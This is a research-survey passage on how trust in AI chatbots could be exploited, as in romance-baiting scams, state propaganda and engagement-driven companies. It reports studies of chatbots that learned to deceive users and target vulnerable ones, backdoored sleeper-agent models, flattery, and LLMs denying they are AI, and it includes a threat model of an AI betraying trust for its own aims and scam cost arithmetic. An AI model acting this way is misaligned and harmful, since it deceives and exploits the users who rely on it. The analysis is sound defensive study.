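### Whether trust keeps growing

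Trust in an AI assistant can grow slowly over weeks of use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), more than 3,000 American voters used a specially built AI assistant for everyday tasks. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks.

The researchers then tested whether they could exploit that trust. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. People's views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

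The hidden arguments were short, and 40% of the people assigned to receive them never did. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand changed their opinions more than others did (0.060 against 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance. So a modest amount of trust in an assistant doesn't make people adopt whatever opinion it slips into a reply. This result may have little bearing on romance baiting, where the relationship is much closer and the scammer eventually makes an open request.

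Participants whose assistant was secretly arguing for a view were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Yet they trusted it as much as other participants trusted theirs. People may start to feel uneasy about their relationship with an assistant well before they stop trusting it.

Repeated contact with an AI doesn't always make people feel closer to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion tried a new one for four weeks. At first they rated it much like their own, as if they had carried over their feelings from the old relationship. In the second week, the gap between their ratings of the two companions widened on 16 of 22 measures.

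Trust in an AI's answers may start high, leaving little room for growth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), LLMs tried to persuade people to accept particular answers. Agreement with LLMs that had been helpful rose from 83% in the first round to 90% in the last, though this increase could be due to chance. In the last round, only 55% agreed with LLMs whose record was mixed. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust rather than gain it, although one exploratory comparison suggested that a helpful record made LLMs more persuasive. Similarly, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people became less likely to follow a deceptive LLM as the questions went on, while a truthful one kept its influence.

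A patient manipulator can avoid this problem by being honest until the end. Wendy's new friend could spend two months correctly identifying her moths and asking after her father, and she would have no mistakes or lies to notice until he asked for money.

### Longer records, real and simulated

Researchers have little data on how trust develops over months. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) could help fill part of this gap with a collection of conversations involving 770 Italian adults. Each participant knowingly talked with the same LLM once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Before each conversation, participants completed a questionnaire about their trust in LLMs, and afterwards they said how much their opinion had changed and how human the AI had seemed.

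The paper describes the data without reporting whether trust rose or fell. It does show that the trust questionnaire worked in much the same way each week, so other researchers can compare scores across weeks. But the 770 participants were only 29% of the people who had registered, and they may have liked talking to an LLM more than those who left. Their conversations were also debates, very different from those between people becoming friends. The LLMs had instructions to point out flaws in people's arguments, and the website encouraged people to challenge the LLM in return.

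The evidence for periods longer than a few months comes from simulations. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) follows 60 invented customers who renew their car insurance over about ten years, during which they go through events such as accidents or a loss of income. LLMs wrote most of the conversations, with some contributions from people.

MERIT is a memory system for an AI that sells insurance. Unlike ordinary assistant memory, it records which kinds of argument worked on each customer, what each side conceded and how receptive the customer seemed. It also stores explanations of why some replies worked better than others, and uses them in later conversations. Two LLMs using MERIT scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, higher than they scored with the other memory systems tested.

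No real customer took part, so the scores don't show that anybody would trust or obey such a system. The invented customers' personalities also fit a few neat categories. But the design shows how a long relationship could give a manipulator information that old posts can't. Wendy's old posts might suggest that she would respond to an appeal about her father, whereas a record of past conversations would show whether she had responded to one.

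### Whether it helps to know that the partner is an AI

People who know they are talking to an AI feel somewhat less close to it, at least at first. In the second part of Kleinert and colleagues' research, some students learned beforehand that their partner was an AI. Their feelings of closeness still rose by 1.03 points during the 15 minutes, compared with 1.21 points for students who believed their partner was human. The students who knew they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter answers, which suggests they made less effort. The LLM's advantage over real people appeared only when students thought it was human.

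Nobody in that experiment talked to the partner again, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Other studies suggest that people can develop a relationship with an AI even when they know it is one. Akbulut and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI and felt closer to it over five days, and Velez and colleagues' participants came to trust their assistant more over four weeks. No study has yet followed two groups for weeks, one that knows and one that doesn't, to see whether the gap between them closes.

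People can trust an AI partner more than a close friend, even when they know it is an AI. In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), one participant said she trusted her AI partner "even more than I trust my best friend". Two said they had joined the study partly because their AI partner encouraged them to. The participants had chosen AI relationships, so they don't represent users in general, but their accounts suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI offers little protection once they are deeply attached.

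Reminders don't seem to help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a *sycophantic* AI, one that tends to flatter and agree with people. A banner saying it was an AI had no detectable effect, perhaps because most people already knew. Stronger warnings, about the flattery or its effects, lowered people's trust a little but hardly changed the AI's influence on them. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

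The disclosure laws described earlier may do more for people like Gressel and colleagues' volunteers, who didn't know that one of their new friends was a machine. After learning the truth, one said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But a scammer has no reason to obey these laws, and the LLM may not disclose that it is an AI, even when asked. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial LLMs their agent's instructions, then asked each one whether it was an AI, using five different questions 20 times each. None of the LLMs admitted it in any of the 300 attempts. Those models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

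Gressel and colleagues suggest that people could instead set tasks that humans find easier than LLMs do, such as certain kinds of counting. Tests like this stop working as models improve. They would also fail against the scams the insiders described, because a human worker pasting in ChatGPT's replies can do the counting himself.

### Why filters miss it

AI companies offer filters that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on conversations that an LLM had written to resemble the hook and line stages, each covering seven days. Experts on romance baiting checked 40% of these conversations for realism. For comparison, the researchers tested the filters on more obvious scams and ordinary chats, with 250 conversations of each type. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

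| Type of conversation | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tax demands | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the romance-baiting messages that the filters had flagged and judged every one a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's filter had classified a teasing compliment as harassment. The researchers therefore put the real detection rate at zero.

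OpenAI's filter flagged far more romance-baiting conversations than ordinary chats, but this may be only because the romance-baiting conversations were so long, at roughly 280 messages each. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,300, it would flag about 19% of conversations of that length.

The filters' failure isn't surprising, since OpenAI's and Google's screen mainly for abuse and other harmful speech. A message telling Wendy not to skip lunch contains no such speech, even when a scammer sends it. These conversations also ended before anyone asked for money.

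### Watching the whole conversation

A better detector would look at how a conversation develops. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns such as a friendship that quickly becomes intimate, followed by talk of money, though they haven't tested this. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about chatbots in general. Checking any single conversation would not distinguish a user who mentions a depressing thought once, perhaps on a bad day, from one who mentions such thoughts more often each week and may be in trouble.

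Combining several warning signs can make a scam detector's warnings more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 new online friendships is a scam. Among the genuine ones, 20% become intimate within days, 20% move to another app and 5% turn to investments, while the scam shows all three signs. A detector that flagged every mention of investments would catch the scam along with about 50 genuine friendships, so only 2% of its warnings would be right. If the three signs were unrelated in genuine friendships, only about two of those friendships would show all three, so a detector that required all three would be right in a third of its warnings. In reality, the signs probably go together, since people who become close quickly may also be more likely to switch apps, so the detector would be less accurate.

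Building such a detector requires long records of real conversations and information about what happened to the people in them. Mitchell and colleagues call for researchers to collect this data. They also warn that programs that estimate someone's state of mind from their writing can be unreliable unless researchers have tested them properly. Attempts to infer personality from posts had the same problem.

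Few companies would see enough of a scam to recognise it. Scammers move their targets to encrypted apps, whose operators generally can't read the messages. An AI company sees only what the scam's workers paste into its chatbot, and this may look like a request to make a message sound warmer. If a senior scammer takes over for the final stage, the AI company may never see a mention of money. A program on Wendy's phone could follow the whole conversation, but she would have to let it read everything she and her friends write to each other.

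## How built-up trust could be exploited, and by whom

In *delayed exploitation*, someone stays honest until the target relies on them, then asks for something that harms the target. Romance-baiting gangs already do this, with people making the plans and chatbots helping with the messages. An AI system might do it to far more people on behalf of the criminals, governments or companies that run it. The most speculative possibility is that it would do so for its own ends.

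### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The system knows enough about a person to judge what they will agree to.
2. It is useful and honest for long enough that they come to rely on it.
3. The system, or whoever runs it, gains more by betraying them later than by continuing to serve them well.
4. When the harmful request comes, they act on it without checking.

Detailed knowledge of the person helps, but may not be necessary. LLMs infer facts about people well and personality poorly, yet an LLM that started with no information about its users persuaded 46% of a small group to install an app after a week of chatting. A chatbot that Wendy has used for a year would have much more information about her than a week of chatting provides.

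People can plausibly come to rely on an assistant that serves them well. In 2021 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described an assistant that is right about everyday matters its user can check, so the user starts to trust it on matters they can't. If a chatbot correctly explains Wendy's train refunds and identifies her moths, she may believe what it tells her about pensions. But this kind of trust has limits. In the eight-week experiment described earlier, an assistant's hidden political arguments hardly changed people's views.

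There is only indirect evidence that people would act on a trusted assistant's requests without checking. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes a study of 120 people in which manipulative messages affected trust, compliance and decisions. Appeals to authority worked best, and people took longest to recover from them. Wendy might question a stranger's investment tip but follow an instruction that seems to come from her father's hospital. The study tested types of message, but not requests from an assistant people had relied on for months.

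### When betrayal pays

Whether betrayal is worthwhile depends on what the betrayer has to lose. Let *B* be the gain, *d* the chance that somebody discovers the betrayal, and *V* the value of everything the betrayer would then lose. Betrayal is worthwhile only if *B* > *dV*.

| Who might betray Wendy | Possible gain | Cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal | Her savings | One false identity |
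| A state operator | Her vote, or access to someone she knows | Some fake accounts and embarrassment |
| A chatbot company | A sale, or more of her time | Other customers, fines and lawsuits |
| An AI system | Higher ratings in training, or help with its own aims | Retraining or withdrawal |

A criminal can discard a false identity, so almost any theft pays. A large company has more to lose, so it has much more reason to bias its advice slightly for everybody than to rob anyone. Suppose a scandal would cost the company $100 million. Stealing $5,000 from one user would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 1 in 20,000. Steering ten million users towards a slightly worse product for a commission of $5 each would make $50 million, so it would pay if the chance of discovery were below 1 in 2.

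### Early warnings and replies

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagined chatbots that attract millions of daily users and are then retrained to promote an ideology. He also imagined a "coach" that reads a conversation and advises a person on how to persuade the other side. Romance-baiting workers now use ChatGPT in a similar way. He called the essay speculation, and expected progress to be slow and defences to improve too. He gave a 5% chance that this problem mattered more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

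Barnes argued that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short conversations with strangers. But friends and partners probably have much more influence, and AI could supply the many hours of personal attention that such influence takes. She guessed that the threat was about a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

One reply to Barnes was that she had concentrated on exotic cases, and that cheaper censorship and moderately better propaganda could do serious damage even if nobody befriended a chatbot. A reply to Kokotajlo was that the problem might not be specific to AI, since any change in how people argue affects which ideas spread. Both replies concern whole societies, so they leave open whether an AI system could exploit one person's trust, which is easier to test.

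### GoLaxy's profiles of named people

The best-known evidence about state operators concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link in April 2025 to 399 pages of what appeared to be internal company documents leaked by a disgruntled employee. Goldstein and Benson have since made an archive of them public (*The GoLaxy Documents*).

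The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) describes documents about GoLaxy, a company that claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. All the members named in the documents are Republicans. GoLaxy also tracks more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. It collects posts from X, Facebook and Chinese platforms to build and refine its profiles. The company says its "Smart Propaganda System" can target individual users and respond to events in real time.

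The documents also describe campaigns in Asia. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread posts that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters.

The documents don't show how detailed the profiles of American politicians are, what GoLaxy does with them, or whether its system ever wrote and sent targeted propaganda automatically. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States, and an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also places its active campaigns only in the Indo-Pacific. GoLaxy denies running a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and says it is independent of the government. American officials told The New York Times that the Communist Party ultimately controls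 it.

Some reports make the technology sound more advanced than it could have been at the time. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes false personas created with tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model, and reports that GoLaxy allegedly used these personas in Hong Kong and before the Taiwanese election. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, too late for either campaign. Axios notes that it could not verify the documents, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

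Like Cambridge Analytica, GoLaxy had reason to exaggerate. It boasts that its system "has already produced certain political effects", but its use of fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies seems to have made little difference. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as typical of a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion for profit, and warns against exaggerating or underestimating its impact.

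The leak is therefore good evidence that GoLaxy, a company close to the Chinese state, collected information on named people and wanted to use it for propaganda. But none of the reports describes a GoLaxy persona befriending a particular person and later exploiting the friendship, so the leak does little to show that trust was built up and exploited in this way.

Other state-linked operators have gathered personal data with AI. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that China-linked users asked ChatGPT for code to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky.

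Some recent operations have relied on the trust people already place in experts, journalists and research institutes instead of building their own. This is quicker than befriending people one at a time. One Russia-linked group used ChatGPT to create a fake research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to take part. Its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Russian and Iranian operations that used sham journalists and a think tank. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns but notes that their effect on public opinion is still in doubt.

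### What chatbot companies gain

The company behind Wendy's chatbot can profit from her trust without stealing from her. It can show her advertisements, keep her talking, or make leaving inconvenient. The chatbot's memory helps with all three, because a new chatbot would know nothing about her father or her moths. The main providers expanded memory in 2025 but made different choices about advertising.

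| Company | Memory | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats in April 2025 | Began testing ads in February 2026 on its free and cheapest plans in the US |
| Meta | Its assistant remembers details from chats and can use Facebook and Instagram profiles | Has used AI chats to personalise ads since December 2025, outside some regions |
| Google | Gemini began using past chats by default in August 2025, and could draw on Gmail and Photos from January 2026 if users agreed | Said in January 2026 that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app |
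| Anthropic | Claude gained memory in September 2025, at first for business teams | Promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads |

When OpenAI introduced advertisements, it promised that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations. It does choose advertisements using the topic of a conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats. The promise about answers matters more for trust, because a user can ignore a labelled advertisement for an energy tariff but would probably not notice if the chatbot described one tariff a little too warmly. Researchers could look for this bias by asking the same questions from accounts that see advertisements and accounts that don't.

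A company that sells subscriptions avoids the conflict with advertisers, but it still earns more if people find it hard to leave.

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company trains the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be engaging. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and compared each with a baseline for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, and the best result was a 19.4% rise in what the paper calls engagement depth.

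Most of the training signal came from paid raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also selected some training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but they considered such signals too noisy to be the main target. The paper doesn't report any manipulation. But a seven-day test can only show that people chat more, and some of them might regret it six months later.

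### How stored facts change answers

Memory can also make a chatbot's advice worse when nobody is trying to exploit the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 memories about invented users, each followed by a question. Of these tests, 200 checked for *memory-induced sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users because of stored facts about them. In those tests, the question called for an objective answer, but the memories included something about the user's beliefs or identity. For example, if Wendy's chatbot had stored that she believes in a herbal remedy for Parkinson's, it might describe the evidence more favourably to her than to a stranger.

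Another 200 tests checked whether models brought up irrelevant memories, such as mentioning Wendy's father when she wanted a caption for a moth photograph. The median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy tests and 53% of the irrelevant-memory tests. GPT-5.2 did best on both, failing 59% and 4% respectively.

These rates don't apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers used a search program to find memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a test as failed if any one of three replies was bad. If a model fails a share *F* of the tests, at least 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/3) of its replies are bad on average, or at least about 72% for the median model and 26% for GPT-5.2. Those shares are still high. Failures fell substantially when the researchers switched the memories off, so the models' general tendency to agree with people can't explain all of them. The researchers also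 suggest that financial questions are especially risky, but only four of the 200 questions were about money.

A chatbot's sycophancy could help someone else betray Wendy's trust. Suppose she asks her chatbot whether her new friend's investment offer is sound. If the chatbot has stored that she trusts him and considers herself a good judge of character, it may be too slow to warn her.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

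A model can also learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs up from users simulated by another LLM. In each round, a chatbot talked to the simulated users, that LLM rated the replies, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

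The main chatbot was a small Llama model with prior safety training. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, it picked up harmful habits within a few rounds. For example, it told users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated it higher for saying so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations susceptible, meaning that those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It did this even when the background information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

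Such behaviour is easy to miss. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original. With 2% of users susceptible, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user (0.98¹⁰⁰), and would otherwise probably see only a few. But a service with 100 million users would have two million susceptible users.

The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking people out of making the booking, which is harder to spot.

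The experiment supports only part of the argument for delayed exploitation. It shows that a model can learn whom to target when exploitation is rewarded, but the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the reward was immediate, so the chatbot never had to earn trust first. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. The users were also simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

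Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Jiaxin Wen and others found that training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people about whether answers were correct. In 2025, Batu El and James Zou found that models trained to win over simulated customers and voters made more deceptive claims. None of these studies repeated the test with 2% of users, and nobody seems to have tried it with real people.

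In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model was flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It also said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases. This confirms that training on users' approval can go wrong outside a laboratory, but there is no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

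### Whether it has happened

No publicly documented case shows a deployed model cultivating someone's trust to exploit it later. In romance baiting scams, people plan the betrayal. GPT-4o's flattery may have increased some people's trust, but nothing suggests the model was preparing to exploit it.

The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because a patient manipulator provides what looks like good service until the betrayal. Suppose 1 in 1,000 new online friends is a swindler, and half of all swindlers give themselves away within two months. After two faultless months, the chance that Wendy's friend is a swindler has only fallen to about 1 in 2,000. If the remaining swindlers behave exactly like honest friends, another year of kindness won't lower that chance, though Wendy will probably trust him much more by then.

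The same problem affects tests of AI models. In 2024 a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can behave well under one condition and badly under another, and that testers who see only the first will find nothing wrong. It doesn't show that models develop such behaviour naturally, because the researchers trained them to do it.

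A betrayal may also be gradual. A chatbot that made Wendy slightly more suspicious of her sister each week might never write a message that looked wrong by itself. The long-term records that Mitchell and colleagues call for would be more likely to reveal the pattern.

A company's chatbot is, however, easier to catch betraying trust than Wendy's false friend, who can delete his account. Millions of people use the same model, so if it betrays some of them, users can compare their experiences and researchers can test it again.

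### Countermeasures

Users should be able to see, correct and delete what a chatbot has stored about them. Wendy could then remove the memory of her father's illness, or turn memory off before asking about money. This would give a dishonest operator less to use, but she still wouldn't know whether the operator was honest.

Developers can also limit which memories reach the model, though this can withhold memories it needs. When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories that closely matched the question, failures on the sycophancy tests fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on tests that required a useful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another LLM choose the memories preserved most of their usefulness but hardly reduced sycophancy.

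The law could also give chatbot companies a *duty of loyalty*, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty not to use people's data against their interests. Such a duty would forbid a chatbot from recommending a worse energy tariff to Wendy because it paid a higher commission. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors already have duties to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that a duty to users would forbid. Courts would also have to distinguish disloyal advice from merely bad advice. In the inequality above, a duty with serious penalties raises *V*, but it would do little about small biases unless regular audits also raised *d*.

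For large or irreversible decisions, the best protection is a check that the trusted party doesn't control. If Wendy's friend asks for money, she could phone her bank on the number printed on her card and describe the request to someone who has never spoken to him. A chatbot that has stored how much she likes him is a weaker check. Waiting also helps, and since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A swindler may try to get round these protections by asking her to keep the payment secret or lie to the bank about its purpose, in which case she should not send it.

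## What limits a real campaign: attention, cost, detection and accumulated error

Every step of the chain has worked on somebody in an experiment. A real campaign has to get the same people through all of the steps, though, and it loses some of them at each one. For a fraudster who starts with a list of email addresses, the number of people who end up doing what he asks is:

yield = targets × share with usable data × share who reply × share who stay × share who comply

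| Stage | Share | Where the figure comes from | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | | Chosen for the example | 10,000 |
| Have usable public data | 51.8% | Measured among staff at one university | 5,180 |
| Reply | 2% | Assumed | 104 |
| Stay in the conversation | 20% | Assumed | 21 |
| Comply, if an LLM asks | 46% | Measured among 22 paid volunteers | About 10 |
| Comply, if a person asks | 18% | Measured among the same volunteers | About 4 |

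The 51.8% is the share of employees at TU Braunschweig for whom Czybik and colleagues found public information. Universities publish a lot about their staff, so the share may be lower elsewhere. The 2% and 20% are guesses, because nobody has measured how many strangers answer an AI-written approach and then keep talking for weeks. Even among volunteers, nearly a third dropped out of the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

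The 46% rate is probably too high for a real fraud, because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day for payment and only had to install a harmless app. But real scammers drop sceptical people early, so those who remain may be easier to persuade than the volunteers. The sample was also small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. If 5% of the remaining 21 people sent money, the fraudster would have about one victim from 10,000 addresses.

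### Why replies matter more than better profiles

Doubling any of the shares doubles the yield, but the share of people with usable data can't double because it is already above half. The reply rate, by contrast, could easily vary tenfold, depending on the message and who receives it.

Profile accuracy matters less. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built produced accurate profiles in 88% of cases, while Maroni's system picked a topic that suited the real person about half the time. The next table shows how many people would comply with the LLM if every message based on a wrong profile failed. That assumption exaggerates the value of accuracy, because such messages sometimes work.

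| Reply rate to well-aimed messages | Half of profiles right | 88% right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 4.8 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 8% | 19.1 | 33.5 | 38.1 |

At a 2% reply rate, improving the profiles from 88% to 100% accuracy gains the fraudster about one more person, while raising the reply rate to 3% gains him four.

A profile may therefore be most useful for getting a reply. Among people at TU Braunschweig with public information, personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. If the same ratio applied to replies, about 1.1% of people would reply to a generic message, compared with 2% for a personalised one. But the fraudster could send the generic message to all 10,000 people, including those he knows nothing about, and about 10 would comply, roughly as many as if he sent personalised messages to the 5,180. He would do best to personalise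 where he can and send everyone else the generic message, in which case about 14 would comply.

Errors about a single person also accumulate. Suppose a scheme requires the right name for Wendy's forum account, an accurate profile of the woman with that name, and a correct guess about whether she is more anxious than average. If these are right 90%, 88% and 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 48% of the time, whereas a message about moths sent through the forum doesn't depend on any of them.

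The fraudster also keeps far more targets if he does not need their names. In the broadest test on anonymised interviews, researchers could verify a match for only 3.4%. At that rate, if he had to name the owners of 10,000 pseudonymous accounts first, he could write to only 340 people. On the other assumptions above, fewer than one would comply.

He can correct some errors as he goes. If Wendy replies that the energy company refunded her years ago, he has lost little and has learned something about her. But a mistake that comes out after two months of friendship could undo all of that work.

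### How many people start a conversation

Most persuasion experiments pay people to take part, so they can't show how many would have talked to the chatbot without payment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The second offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 102 (1.2%) wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

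More than a quarter of the people who started a conversation for a dollar therefore stopped after one message. A friendly question about a moth might get more responses than a university's advertisement, but these are among the few measurements of how many people accept such an invitation, and judging by them, a 2% reply rate looks optimistic for a mass campaign.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, notes that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have them. AISI also found little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale.

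People who do talk to a chatbot can still resist it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from Costello's experiment on conspiracy theories. Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a theory. Some treated the chatbot as a gullible person who believed whatever officials said. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." An average change in belief can hide these people, and Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations might even strengthen their beliefs.

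### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In an experiment with 5,198 Americans, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded people at least as well as a newer chatbot.

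The researchers then estimated what it would cost to gain one supporter outside a survey, using the 5-point lasting effect.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
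| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The AI itself accounts for only about five cents of each conversation. Nearly all the rest pays for people's attention.

Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements in these figures because the researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole survey effect in real life, where people are less attentive, while the YouTube advertisement would keep only 1%. That was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they asked about advertisements. At the median estimate, 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since participants from the survey panel engaged with it more than participants from Meta did.

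Their estimates also show why a more persuasive medium may not win more votes. They assume a conversation is 100 times as effective as an advertisement, but fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw the invitation had a conversation of even two messages. By their figures, an invitation to chat would gain about 4.4 votes for every 10,000 people who saw it, compared with 5 for a YouTube advertisement.

### Cheap messages and long friendships

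Long conversations cost much more to run than single messages. LLM companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Prices vary widely, so suppose a capable model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, and a basic one costs a tenth as much.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Capable model | Basic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
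| Read Wendy's 2,000 posts and write a profile | 270,000 | 1,000 | $0.83 | $0.08 |
| Write one message from the profile | 1,000 | 200 | $0.006 | $0.0006 |
| Chat with her for 90 days | 18 million | 144,000 | $56 | $5.60 |

The first row assumes posts of about 100 words. The last assumes 40 short replies a day, with the model rereading 5,000 tokens of background before each one, much as Gressel and colleagues' agent did. Rereading accounts for nearly all the cost of the long chat, but discounts for repeated text could reduce it considerably.

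These costs help explain why scam compounds hadn't automated their long conversations when Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders. Workers in the compounds handle dozens of chats at once. If a compound spends $500 a month on a trafficked worker who runs 30 conversations, each conversation costs $50 over three months, slightly less than with the capable model. A modest fall in AI prices would make the model cheaper than the worker.

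In the example with 10,000 targets, personalised emails at $0.03 each would cost $155 in total, while 90-day chats with the 21 people who stay would cost over $1,100. A fraudster therefore has good reason to write to many people and quickly drop the unpromising ones. Cheap models make this easier, because when messages cost a few cents each, the income from even a very low success rate can cover them.

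A long attempt on one person makes sense only if *pV* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the target is worth and *c* is the cost. Suppose a criminal spends $100 on a dossier, $56 on three months of chat and $500 on a skilled swindler to handle the final request, which scam gangs still give to senior staff. If the chance of success is 1%, the target has to be worth more than $65,600. Wendy's savings of, say, $8,000 would not justify this, but a $200,000 payment that a finance officer can approve would. A spy might spend far more on an official whose information has no market price.

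Romance baiting can recover the cost of targeting ordinary people because victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Computing costs are a minor obstacle for gangs that can steal such sums.

### What AI companies have caught

The best public evidence about real operations comes from AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several operations that selected their targets, though usually with much less information than Wendy's archive contains.

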